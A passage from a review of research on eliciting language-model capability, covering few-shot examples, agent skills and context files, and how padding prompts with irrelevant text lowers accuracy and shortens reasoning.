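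| Field | No examples | Ten examples | Change (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 88.3% | 72.7% | −15.7 |
| Chemistry | 66.0% | 59.8% | −6.2 |
| Physics | 85.0% | 85.2% | +0.2 |
| Biology | 71.2% | 72.5% | +1.3 |
| Geoscience | 55.3% | 68.7% | +13.3 |

Across all five fields, the score fell by only 1.4 pp, so a tester who looked only at the overall score would have missed both large effects. Each field has just 12 tasks, so one or two unusual tasks could distort its result, but the pattern held when Jang and colleagues dropped the two most extreme tasks in each field. With examples, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3 also did worse in economics and better in geoscience.

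Jang and colleagues propose that the examples lead the model to fit a pattern to the numbers instead of recalling the relevant formula. They had GPT-4o classify the written reasoning, and its labels matched human judgement in 96% of a sample of 100. In economics, the share of answers that relied on a recalled formula fell from 100% with no examples to 80% with ten. The share also fell in the other four fields. In one economics task about two competing firms, the model correctly calculated the quantity sold from theory, but then estimated the benefit to consumers by drawing a straight line between two of the examples. It got 1,544.8, when the correct answer was 1,481.5.

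The switch to pattern fitting explains only part of the changes in accuracy. In economics, the accuracy of answers that still relied on a formula also fell, from 88.3% to 78.2%. If it had stayed at 88.3%, the overall score with examples would have been about 81%, so the switch accounts for roughly half of the loss.

In geoscience, most of the gain came from answers that still used a formula. Their accuracy rose from 54.1% to 71.6%, and without that rise the overall score would have been about 57%. Jang and colleagues found that the model often knew the right formula in this field but applied it with the wrong convention for a parameter. The examples gave it a way to find the right convention, which, like the private rules in Tian and colleagues' files, it could not have worked out from the question.

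These results concern examples that omit the reasoning steps. The examples that helped PaLM 540B with word problems in 2022 included those steps, and a list of facts is another kind of material. A tester who wants a model to use what it knows should therefore not assume that examples without reasoning steps are harmless, even if they are all correct.

### Documents, rules and checks

In *What Should an LLM Know?*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) asked GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to suggest settings for software such as databases and compilers. Testing each setting takes substantial resources, so each method could measure at most 24 in total. The model saw four measured examples and proposed four more settings, and a conventional search program continued from there. The table gives the number of datasets, out of 49, on which each method's final result was statistically as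 good as that of the best method.

| Method | Datasets in the top group |
|---|---|
| Four measured examples only | 36 |
| Examples and retrieved documentation | 33 |
| Examples and a summary of ten trial measurements | 33 |
| Examples and rules that the model wrote | 36 |
| The same, with each suggestion checked against the rules | 44 |
| Search program without a language model | 34 |

Srinivasan and Menzies conclude that domain knowledge helps only when something checks it, but their experiment supports a narrower claim about supplied knowledge. Simply giving the model the documentation brought no benefit. It may have done harm on the datasets with the most settings, where prompts with documentation placed in the top group on 9 of 17, compared with 13 for prompts with examples only. The successful method used the model's own rules, and no version checked suggestions against the documentation,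 so the experiment doesn't show whether the documentation would have helped if combined with a check.

The method that included the check also used seven calls to the model and about 25,600 tokens, compared with one call and 1,700 tokens for the examples alone. No other method used a similar number of tokens without a check, so some of the improvement may come from the additional reasoning. Still, writing the rules down achieved nothing by itself. The model could state a sensible rule and then propose settings that broke it.

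In a smaller study, nine specialists corrected the model's rules for eight datasets. They accepted 47 of its 61 initial claims, rejected or changed nine, and were unsure about five. One expert narrowed a claim that new requirements raise a project's cost because they thought it didn't hold for small changes. With the corrected rules, the model's results were in the top group on seven of the eight datasets. The search program without a language model did equally well, and eight datasets are too few to show which method is better.

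### Removing a paper but keeping its data

The last experiment took background away. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, asked Claude Opus 5 to build simple prediction programs for tasks from published scientific studies, and compared them with the deep learning systems in those studies. Their measure of strength is

(program's score − trivial score) / (published system's score − trivial score)

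where the trivial score comes from a method such as always predicting the average. A strength of 1 therefore means that the simple program matched the published system.

On nine tasks, the median strength was 0.88 when the model had the full text of the paper and all the training data. In two conditions without the paper's text, it was 0.83 and 0.82. Cutting the training data to a tenth lowered it to 0.62, and removing the data lowered it to 0.17. Only removing all the training data had a statistically significant effect. With so few tasks, the test could miss a gain of 0.05 from the paper's text.

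The paper describes the problem and how its authors approached it, but a model that can write and run code can learn much of what it needs from the data. The agents in Tian and colleagues' experiment could also inspect their input files, but those files contained no information about the private rules.

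## Tests of written guidance given to AI agents

Tian and colleagues put their private rules in a file for the agent to read, and businesses often supply background to agents in the same way. In a test called SkillsBench, such files raised the average pass rate by nearly 17 percentage points, but two studies of instruction files in software projects found almost no effect. The most likely explanation is that a file helps when it contains something the agent needs and could not have found itself, but the evidence is mostly indirect.

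### Skills, context files and manuals

A skill is a folder of instructions for one kind of work. It always contains a text file called SKILL.md and may also contain scripts, templates or reference documents. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent loads a skill in stages. The agent first receives only the names and short descriptions of the available skills. If one looks relevant, the agent opens its main instructions, and then its other files as needed. If a hospital turned its handbook's chapter on calcium into a skill, an agent working on invoices would be given only the chapter's name and description.

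A context file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, contains standing information about one software project, such as its layout, coding conventions and the commands that run its tests. The harness typically puts the whole file in the prompt at the start of a session, whether or not the task needs it.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests how well agents help a phone company's simulated customers fix faults such as a lost data connection. Tian and colleagues report that a step-by-step manual raised GPT-4.1's pass rate on the 114 telecom tasks from 34.2% to 51.8%, and o4-mini's from 42.1% to 59.4%. Both models are now long out of date. Barres and colleagues had language models draft the telecom guidance from the tasks and their solutions, then edited it by hand, so it probably fitted the test more closely than a real company's manual fits its customers' problems.

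### SkillsBench

For *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled 87 tasks from eight fields and paired each task with one or more skills based on public sources or a contributor's own experience. They estimate that 81 of the tasks would take a specialist at least an hour. Eighteen combinations of model and harness attempted every task three times with the skills and three times without, and a program checked each result. The task instructions never mentioned the skills, so the agents had to notice them.

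In one task, agents analyse hedge funds' holdings using the funds' filings with the US securities regulator. No agent completed it without skills. The pass rate was 68.5% with a skill that explains where to find the filings, how their tables work and how to compare quarters.

Across all the tasks, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved. The table shows seven of the 18.

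| Model and harness | Without skills | With skills | Gain (pp) | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, OpenHands | 51.5% | 67.3% | +15.8 | 32.6% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8% | 66.5% | +19.7 | 37.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% | +18.2 | 31.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, OpenHands | 42.1% | 53.1% | +11.1 | 19.1% |
| GLM 5.1, OpenHands | 32.7% | 58.4% | +25.7 | 38.1% |
| MiniMax M2.7, OpenHands | 18.1% | 34.9% | +16.8 | 20.5% |
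| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, OpenHands | 16.0% | 20.1% | +4.1 | 4.9% |
| Mean of all 18 | 33.9% | 50.5% | +16.6 | 25.5% |

Normalised gain is the share of the possible improvement that the skills achieved:

g = (pass rate with skills − pass rate without) / (100% − pass rate without)

For GPT-5.5 in Codex, the skills raised the score from 46.8% to 66.5%, a gain of 19.7 pp. The most they could have added was 100 − 46.8 = 53.2 pp, so the normalised gain is g = 19.7 / 53.2 = 37.0%. Ranking models by normalised gain can reverse their order by percentage points gained. In OpenHands, MiniMax M2.7 gained slightly more percentage points than GPT-5.5, but its normalised gain was 20.5%, against 32.6% for GPT-5.5, because it started from a much lower score.

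The effect of skills also depended on the harness. Claude Opus 4.7 scored about the same in Claude Code and OpenHands without skills, but with skills it scored 8 percentage points higher in Claude Code than in OpenHands. A score with skills therefore depends on how well the harness presents them as well as on what they contain.

The average gain of 16.6 pp doesn't show how much skills would help on tasks in general. The contributors' checklist required each task to be significantly easier with skills, and reviewers rejected tasks where skills made no measurable difference. Li and colleagues also chose high-quality skills. On their 12-point scale, the skills in the test average 10.1, while publicly available skills average 6.2.

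Some of the gain also came from details of how the tests were marked. Li and colleagues examined the ten tasks with the largest gains, which averaged 67 percentage points. Helpful features of the skills included ready-made scripts with sensible settings and the exact file format that a checking program required. An agent that does the analysis correctly but saves it in the wrong format fails, much as a model can lose marks on a written test because the marking program can't extract its answer.

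### Differences between fields and skills

Gains were largest in natural science, where the pass rate rose from 42.0% to 70.8% (+28.8 pp), and smallest in mathematics and operations research, where it rose from 45.7% to 55.4% (+9.7 pp). Li and colleagues suggest that models have seen less training data about specialised procedures such as scientific signal processing. The two fields had similar room to improve, since their pass rates without skills were close, but skills removed about half of the failures in natural science and less than a fifth in mathematics. Perhaps the failures in science more often came from not knowing a procedure. With only 14 tasks in one field and eight in the other, a different choice of tasks might narrow the gap considerably.

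Scores rose more on tasks that came with few skills. The gain was 18.0 percentage points with one skill, 19.0 with two or three, and 10.1 with four or more. Shorter instructions also went with larger gains, which were 19.0 and 21.5 points for the two shorter groups, 14.5 for detailed instructions and 0.7 for the longest. Li and colleagues conclude that focused guidance works better than exhaustive guidance.

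However, these comparisons are between different tasks, and only five tasks had the longest instructions. Documents may help less on the tasks that needed long ones. The test settings also dropped the oldest part of a conversation once it exceeded 8,000 tokens, so long instructions could have displaced other text that the agent needed.

Experiments that keep the task the same have found smaller effects of presentation. *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tested differently presented versions of the skills for 30 SkillsBench tasks. Compared with no skill, the versions raised GPT-5.5's pass rate by 26.7 to 36.0 pp and DeepSeek V4-Flash's by 18.0 to 26.0 pp, but the differences between versions were small and uncertain. On one of their own tasks, Tian and colleagues cut the file from 4,379 bytes to 1,078 by keeping the rules and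 removing the explanations and worked examples. Claude Opus 4.8 passed all five attempts with either version and none without a file.

Skills appeared to lower scores on 13 of the 87 SkillsBench tasks. After reading the records of these runs, Li and colleagues concluded that some skills had led agents to use needlessly heavy methods or software they couldn't debug. They may be right, but the largest drop was 7.4 percentage points, or four of the 54 runs in each condition. Chance could produce a few drops of that size among 87 tasks.

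Cheng and colleagues looked in more detail at whether the skills did harm, testing three models in each of three harnesses. On 32 of the same 87 tasks, the skills helped some combinations of model and harness and hurt others. Some of these differences must also be due to chance, since an agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. In the records they examined, a recommended procedure sometimes hindered the agent when it struggled to carry out or adapt the procedure.

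### Skills that agents write for themselves

If a model already knows a procedure, it might write its own skill so that an expert doesn't have to. Li and colleagues tested this with three combinations of model and harness. One agent session studied the task and wrote skills without solving it, and a new session then attempted the task with those skills.

| Model and harness | No skills | Self-written skills | Experts' skills |
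|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

In SkillsBench, skills that agents wrote for themselves lowered the pass rate by 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points. In SciPredict, too, most models scored lower when given background they had written. But bad advice accounts for only part of the drop in SkillsBench. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs that Li and colleagues examined, the agent never opened the skills. In Claude Code, the writing and solving sessions shared one run, and on one task the writing used up the time for solving.

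When agents did use their own skills, a mistaken assumption could become a fixed rule. In a task about a scanned object, the self-written skill insisted that the measurements were in millimetres and multiplied the result by a conversion factor. Both agents followed it and reported a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The experts' skill specifically warned against assuming millimetres. (Li and colleagues later changed the marking to accept either reading, so this task is also a reminder that the answer key can be debatable.)

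### Skills that agents have to find

SkillsBench makes the right skills available to the agent. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* that this makes the test unrealistic, and that some of the skills nearly give away the solution. In one task, the agent must find the days on which rivers flooded at certain measuring stations. Its three skills describe how to download the water levels, give the exact web address of the flood thresholds and supply code for counting the days. Li and colleagues check for skills that contain answers to a particular task, but a set of skills can pass that check and still set out the steps of the solution.

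Liu, Ji and colleagues ran 84 of the tasks under increasingly difficult conditions. In the hardest condition, the agent had to search 34,198 public skills that did not include the ones written for SkillsBench.

| Skills available to the agent | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench skills, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4% | 38.5% | 41.2% |
| SkillsBench skills, loaded only if the agent chose to | 51.2% | 38.9% | 31.6% |
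| Search of public skills and SkillsBench skills | 40.1% | 33.5% | 26.7% |
| Search of public skills only | 38.4% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
| No skills | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |

For Claude Opus 4.6, the gain over having no skills shrank from 20 percentage points to 3. Even when the right skills were directly available, Claude loaded all of them in only 49% of runs. Adding irrelevant skills to the list reduced this to 31% and the pass rate to 43.5%. Having to search for skills caused further losses, since even the best search method returned only about two thirds of the right skills in its first five results.

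Kimi scored 2.0 percentage points lower with public skills than with none, and Qwen scored 0.8 points lower. Liu, Ji and colleagues infer that weaker models are more easily misled by poor skills, but these differences are weak evidence for that because they could easily be due to chance on 84 tasks.

The agents did better when they could adapt the skills they found. Claude first attempted the task, then rewrote the retrieved skills to suit it, then started again. This raised its pass rate from 40.1% to 48.2% when the search included the SkillsBench skills, but made no real difference when it didn't (38.4% before and 37.9% after). On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a general agent test that comes with no skills, Claude scored 57.7% without skills, 61.4% with retrieved skills and 65.5% after rewriting them. The first attempt also gave Claude extra practice at the task, so the rewriting may not account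 for the whole gain.

A skill on the right topic can also lack a necessary step. For 23 tasks, Cheng and colleagues compared the skill that a search ranked most relevant with lower-ranked ones. A lower-ranked skill did better in 23% of the comparisons. Choosing skills by whether they covered the operations the task required raised the pass rate by 4.35 to 5.80 pp, or only about one task in 23.

### Context files in software projects

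*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), most of whose authors are at ETH Zurich, tested context files on real changes to Python software. It used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, whose projects had no context files, and 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written a context file. Each agent also generated its own file for every project, using the method its maker recommends. Claude Code ran Sonnet 4.5, Codex ran either GPT-5.2 or the smaller GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code ran Qwen3-30B-Coder.

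| Tasks | Context file | Change in success (pp) | p-value | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | Generated | −0.5 | 0.87 | +20% |
| New tasks | Generated | −2 | 0.37 | +23% |
| New tasks | Developers' | +2.4 | 0.21 | about +19% |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the file had no effect. None of the three changes in success is statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (p = 0.038). A gain of 2.4 pp with a p-value of 0.21 implies a 95% interval from a loss of about 1 pp to a gain of about 6 pp, so the study doesn't rule out a modest benefit from developers' files.

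The agents generally followed the files. For example, they used the package tool uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which explains much of the extra cost. Many of the files included a project overview, but agents with one took no fewer steps to reach the code that needed changing. Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers to include only what an agent needs and can't already get from the project's own documentation.

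Two features of the design make a benefit from context files harder to detect. A language model had rewritten each new task as a detailed specification, which may have supplied information that an agent would otherwise have needed from the context file. The tests also checked only whether the software worked, so a context file that made the agent follow the project's style would not change the score, even though the developers might value it.

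*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared three ways of supplying written guidance on 17 tasks from three Python projects. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 of the tasks, and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted all 17.

| Information supplied | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Whole context file in the prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Separate files to open when needed | 55.6% | 52.9% |

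The differences are small, but the experiment could have missed a large effect. Khatri calculates that it had only a 57% chance of detecting a true difference of 30 percentage points, and that detecting a difference of 10 points would require 120 to 200 tasks. On most tasks an agent either always passed or always failed, so the context file had little chance to change the result.

Khatri examined four close failures, in which the agent failed only a few tests, and found no missing fact that a context file would have supplied. In one, the agent knew enough about the project but chose the wrong design. The software needed to renew a login before it expired, but the agent wrote code that tried again after the login had failed.

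One context file did change how Claude Code worked. It included a warning that the project's full set of tests took more than 20 minutes, which an agent would otherwise learn only by running them. With the file in the prompt, Claude ran the full set an average of 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and finished about 23% sooner. Khatri found this in a handful of tasks after looking through the results, so it needs to be replicated.

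Evidence from other studies is mixed. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, a paper from November 2026, cites evaluations in which instruction files improved success, reduced running time or made no measurable difference to correctness, but it doesn't settle the question itself.

### Rules that an agent cannot look up

Private conventions are the opposite extreme from a project overview. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 51 of 75 runs with Tian and colleagues' file of private conventions, and none without it. With the file, it passed all five runs on eight of the 15 tasks and failed all five on three others, which account for 15 of the 24 failures.

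In the control with wrong rules, the agent had to add up the cost of a product's parts. Tian and colleagues changed three values in the file, including raising an overhead rate from 12% to 15%, and left its length and structure almost the same. The agent passed all five runs with the correct file and failed every run with the altered one.

Qwen3.6-Plus failed all five runs of this task as an agent, even with the correct file. It also failed all five runs of a task about scoring risky clauses in contracts. Tian and colleagues then put the rules and the data into an ordinary conversation, with no files to find and no tools to use. In ten conversations for each task, Qwen stated the rules correctly and got the right answer every time. (The contract task was a shortened version with five contracts.)

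The model could therefore understand and apply the rules. It more likely failed as an agent because it had trouble finding the files, using the tools or saving the answer in the right form. A tester who saw only the agent's score of zero would have badly underestimated the model on both tasks, and more background would not have fixed the problem.

### What the agent could not find for itself

The results above look less contradictory when arranged by how much new information each document gave the agent.

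| Document | Could the agent have found the content itself? | Change in pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Private conventions | No, by design | 0% to 68% |
| Experts' skills in SkillsBench | Some of it, often with difficulty | +16.6 pp |
| Developers' context files | Much of it, from the code and documentation | +2.4 pp, not significant |
| Generated context files | Nearly all of it, since an agent wrote them from the same project | −0.5 and −2 pp, not significant |
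| Self-written skills | Nearly all of it, since the same model wrote them | −8.1 to −11.5 pp |

The middle column is a judgement based on how the researchers made each document, not a measurement. The studies also differ in their tasks, models and harnesses. SkillsBench selected tasks on which skills helped, whereas Gloaguen and colleagues selected ordinary software changes without regard to whether a context file would help. This difference in selection alone could produce much of the gap between 16.6 and 2.4 pp. Internet access also changes what an agent can find. Gloaguen and colleagues allowed it, while SkillsBench sets it for each task and can switch it off.

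*SkillCenter* (2026) comes closest to a direct test. It used the same four models on two kinds of task and included irrelevant skills of matching length. On ordinary programming and data tasks, the models passed 87% to 96% without any skill, and skills found by keyword search did not meaningfully improve on this. Both these skills and the irrelevant ones lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's pass rate by 3 to 4 percentage points, which suggests that added length itself slightly reduces performance. The other tasks depended on arbitrary rules that only one skill contained. Every model scored zero without that skill and between 72% and 100% with it.

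Another 18 tasks asked for details from real scientific papers, such as the dose of a chemical. All four models again scored zero with no skill, with irrelevant skills and with skills from the keyword search. With the right skill in the prompt, they scored between 61% and 78%. The added length of the prompt therefore can't explain the gain. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether length explained the gains in SkillsBench.

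This supports the explanation at the two extremes, where the model either already has enough information or has no way to get the answer. It leaves out the many cases in between, where an agent could find the information with some effort. The models in *SkillCenter* answered in a single reply and couldn't search files, run code or learn from an error. Agents can do all of these, so they may be able to find a fact that is missing from the model's memory in a few steps.

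Guidance may also help when it contains only information the agent could have found for itself. A skill with a tested script, for example, may prevent mistakes or save hours of work even if a strong model could have worked out everything in it. The gain from such a skill would depend on how reliably the agent can do the step unaided, and would shrink as models improve.

A direct test on agents would label each fact in a document by whether the agent could discover it in its working environment. The same agents would then attempt the same tasks with only the discoverable facts, only the undiscoverable ones, the full document, or irrelevant text of equal length. Gloaguen and colleagues removed whole categories of instruction from generated files and saw no change, but those files contained little that the agents couldn't discover. Khatri also leaves open whether a context file would help if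 it contained a fact that the agent provably could not infer.

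## Experiments that lengthen the prompt without adding information

Irrelevant skills only slightly lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's pass rate in *SkillCenter*. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reported much larger losses from padding, up to 85 points on one task. Padding experiments correspond to the irrelevant-text arm of the four-arm comparison. They matter for elicitation because a model that fails a question after 30,000 tokens of unrelated text may be able to answer it without that text. However, most of the largest losses come from small open models, and researchers disagree about what causes them.

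### Separating the evidence from the question

Du and colleagues split short problems into evidence and a question. In the simplest task, the evidence lists the values of 50 variables, and the question is what three of them add up to. The other problems came from GSM8K, MMLU and HumanEval. The researchers inserted up to 30,000 tokens of essays by the investor Paul Graham between the evidence and the question. They kept the evidence in one piece at the start of the prompt, where earlier research suggests models find it most easily.

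In separate runs, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question, and counted only exact copies as correct. They then replaced the essays with blank space. In another version they moved the blank space to the front, so that the evidence and the question were next to each other.

Finally, they masked the padding. A model processes each token by giving different weights to the tokens before it, a step called attention. The mask excluded the padding from this step, but the padding still counted towards the position numbers of later tokens. The model therefore processed the same words as in the short prompt, but with position numbers that placed the evidence 30,000 tokens away from the question.

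The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with 30,000 tokens of padding.

| Model and task | Score without padding | Essays between | Blank space between | Blank space in front | Masked padding between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, variable sums | 96.0% | −85.0 | −48.0 | −20.0 | −50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 87.8% | −12.3 | −7.0 | −7.1 | −19.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 63.2% | −24.2 | −20.2 | −19.4 | −21.1 |
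| Llama 3.1 8B, HumanEval | 57.3% | −47.6 | −31.7 | −18.3 | −50.0 |
| Mistral 7B, variable sums | 68.0% | −66.0 | −28.0 | −17.0 | −34.0 |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 70.6% | −34.2 | −30.0 | −7.9 | −15.1 |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 54.1% | −20.3 | −14.0 | −10.1 | −11.8 |
| Mistral 7B, HumanEval | 34.8% | −34.8 | −11.0 | −9.8 | −7.9 |
| Mean | | −41 | −24 | −14 | −26 |

Essays reduced accuracy more than blank space in the same place, so the content of the padding matters. Moving the blank space to the front, which put the evidence right beside the question, reduced the average loss from 24 points to 14. This suggests that the distance between evidence and question matters too. But even with this arrangement, both models still lost accuracy on every task.

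Small differences in the table mean little, because Du and colleagues ran each experiment once. Mistral's GSM8K score without padding varied across the four experiments, at 70.6%, 70.0%, 64.2% and 64.5%.

The recitation results support the claim that models can find the evidence and still fail, at least up to 15,000 tokens. At that length, the share of exact recitations had fallen by at most 8.2 points on any task, while Llama's accuracy on variable sums had fallen by 60 points. At 30,000 tokens, "perfect retrieval" is too strong, since Mistral's recitation on MMLU had dropped by 28.9 points. A model that can recite the evidence on request may also not look it up when asked only for the answer. That explanation is harder to apply to one published example, in which a model given 25,000 blank spaces correctly restated that x2 equals 100, then wrote that it didn't have the value of x2.

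### Smaller losses in the closed models

Du and colleagues also tested three closed models with blank space between the evidence and the question. At 30,000 tokens, most of the changes (again in percentage points) were small.

| Model | Variable sums | GSM8K | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | −7.0 | −1.0 | −3.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.0 | +6.2 | −3.9 | −1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 | −4.8 | −6.0 | −67.6 | −4.8 |

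The Claude results contain at least one probable error. The rows for variable sums and HumanEval are identical at every length, including 90.2% without padding. That score fits HumanEval, where 148 correct answers out of 164 is 90.2%. Every other model's score on variable sums is a whole number, as it would be with 100 problems, so someone probably copied the HumanEval scores into the variable sums row. The table also labels the model Claude 3.5, while the text says Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

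Claude's MMLU score fell 67.6 points, from 82.2% to 14.6%, when guessing would give about 25%. A score that far below chance suggests that many replies contained no usable answer, perhaps because Claude refused or asked what the blank space was for. The drop is therefore poor evidence that Claude had become unable to answer the questions.

The abstract's range of losses, 13.9% to 85%, doesn't depend on these cells. The upper end is Llama's loss on variable sums with 30,000 tokens of essays, and the lower end matches Mistral's loss on MMLU with 7,500. The abstract presents the range as a result for all five models, but both ends come from the two small open ones. Even for those two, 13.9 is not the smallest loss, since Llama lost only 5.4 points on GSM8K with 7,500 tokens of essays. Excluding Claude, the closed models lost at most 7 points at 30,000 tokens. Du and colleagues didn't test recitation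 in the closed models, which sometimes refused to recite from long prompts.

### Visible and masked padding

Liu (2026) argues in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* that masking introduces a problem of its own, although it appears to be the purest test of length. Liu repeated the masking experiment on MMLU with Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B and also found losses of 11 to 18 percentage points at 30,000 tokens.

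In a second task, the prompt contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for the code. Qwen2.5 1.5B gave the right code 96% to 99% of the time with 32,000 tokens of random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence as padding. When Liu masked the padding, accuracy fell to between 48% and 54%. Liu attributes the drop to the long gaps that masking leaves in the position numbers, because models never encounter such gaps in training. If so, the masked results overstate how much length lowers accuracy in an ordinary prompt.

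Blank space may also be a misleading choice of padding. Du and colleagues chose it as the least distracting kind, but it lowered scores the most when Liu added 4,096 tokens to MMLU questions. Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 59.1% with no padding, 57.5% with visible neutral text, 53.9% with the text masked and 36.0% with blank space. These results come from one very small model, and Liu did not test visible text beyond 4,096 tokens on MMLU, so ordinary text could still harm reasoning in longer prompts.

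### Reciting the evidence before solving

Du and colleagues propose a remedy in which the tester asks the model to copy out the relevant parts of the long prompt, then starts a new conversation that contains only the copied text and the question. With 26,250 tokens of essays in the original prompt, the method raised Mistral's score on GSM8K from 35.5% to 66.7%. It also raised the score from 70.6% to 76.2% when there was no padding to remove, so shortening the prompt probably isn't the only reason it works.

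GPT-4o gained less on two question-answering tasks from RULER, a long-document benchmark. Its largest gain was 4.0 percentage points, at 32,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, it gained 2.2 points on one task and nothing on the other.

The method works only if the model copies the right text. This was easy in the GSM8K prompts, where the evidence was under its own heading at the top. In a real file of laboratory notes, the model might leave out a fact whose importance becomes clear only halfway through the solution, and that fact would then be missing from the second prompt.

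### Shakespeare before an olympiad problem

The models in Du and colleagues' study answered directly or with fairly short working. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) tested five newer models that write thousands of reasoning tokens. They put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays before each problem and labelled the text as old data. The problems were 400 olympiad mathematics questions with short answers and the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, a difficult subset of GPQA.

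| Model | Olympiad, alone | Olympiad, padded | GPQA-Diamond, alone | GPQA-Diamond, padded | Change in reasoning tokens on GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 73.8% | 64.0% | 78.3% | 57.6% | −66% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 85.1% | 82.1% | −44% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 84.1% | 82.6% | −44% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 81.6% | 78.0% | −31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8% | 80.3% | 89.6% | 89.6% | −16% |

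All five models wrote shorter reasoning, and all scored lower on the olympiad problems. On GPQA-Diamond, GPT-OSS-120B lost 20.7 percentage points, but the other four lost only 2 on average. A 3-point loss on that benchmark is about six questions, which could easily be chance. The two models tested on a set of programming problems lost 1 and 2 points.

Padding on the same subject as the problems gave about the same scores as padding with Shakespeare's plays. In an appendix, Rodionov and colleagues replaced the plays with olympiad lemmas and their proofs. GPT-OSS-120B scored 63.5% with the lemmas and 64.0% with the plays, and Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.0% with the lemmas and 67.8% with the plays. The researchers didn't choose lemmas that would help with the particular problems, so the experiment doesn't show whether useful background would make up for the length it adds.

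### Why the reasoning gets shorter

To find out which part of the reasoning became shorter, Rodionov and colleagues identified where each model first stated a candidate answer on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Without padding, Qwen3-32B wrote an average of 797 tokens before its first candidate answer and 2,624 after it. With padding, it wrote 698 before and 1,677 after. About 90% of the reduction therefore came after the first candidate answer, when the model would normally be checking its work. For Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, the figure was about 97%.

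To test whether the padded solutions were more convincing and so needed less checking, the researchers took solutions that Qwen3-32B had written with extra context, removed the last 64 tokens of reasoning and had the model write 64 new ones. They kept the solution so far identical and changed only the text in front of the problem. With no padding, 21% of the traces ended within those 64 tokens, compared with 26% with 128 tokens of padding and 46% with 16,000. The share containing the word "wait", which often introduces a check, fell from 11% with no padding to 5% with 16,000 tokens.

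This is good evidence that padding itself makes Qwen3-32B stop sooner. Rodionov and colleagues report the same trend in other models, but their figures for Gemma 4 31B don't show it for a block of padding. When Gemma continued solutions it had written after a block of Shakespeare, the share that ended was 16.1% both with and without the padding. Gemma did stop sooner when the added text was an earlier exchange about another problem.

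The researchers also tried to make the models think longer. They took the padded olympiad solutions and added "Wait, let's check everything again." With the padding, this raised Gemma's score from 67.0% to 68.3%. When they removed the padding but kept the same solutions, Gemma scored 71.8%, close to its 72.7% on the original problems. Qwen3.5-27B improved less, from 67.8% to 68.5% with the padding and 69.3% without it, compared with 74.5% on the original problems. A prompt that demanded maximum effort made GPT-OSS-120B reason for longer, but it scored 61.8% with padding, slightly below its 64.0% with the standard prompt.

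Extra training on examples with irrelevant text did more to restore the length of Olmo 3 7B's reasoning than its accuracy. After this training, the model wrote 2,806 tokens with 32,000 tokens of padding and 2,869 without it. Padding still lowered its score by 2.3 points, compared with 3.1 points before the extra training.

### When models copy the prompt

Long prompts can also make reasoning longer. In *Copy Less, Ground More*, Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave seven models arithmetic problems whose facts were scattered among many similar but irrelevant descriptions. They measured how much of the reasoning repeated three-token sequences from the prompt. As the prompt grew from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, this overlap rose from 41.5% to 70.8% in Qwen-3.5-Plus and from 20.0% to 29.7% in Claude Opus 4.5. Some overlap is unavoidable because a solution must mention the facts it uses, but the researchers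 also found long copied passages.

DeepSeek-V3.2 was less accurate when its reasoning copied more of the prompt. It solved 55% to 64% of the longest problems when less than 40% of its reasoning matched the prompt in sequences of ten tokens. As copying rose above that level, accuracy fell to 11% and then to zero, and the reasoning grew from about 21,000 tokens to more than 58,000. The pattern remained when Fang and colleagues compared problems with the same number of steps. Copying could still be a symptom of failure as well as a cause, since a model may keep copying because it can't find a fact it needs.

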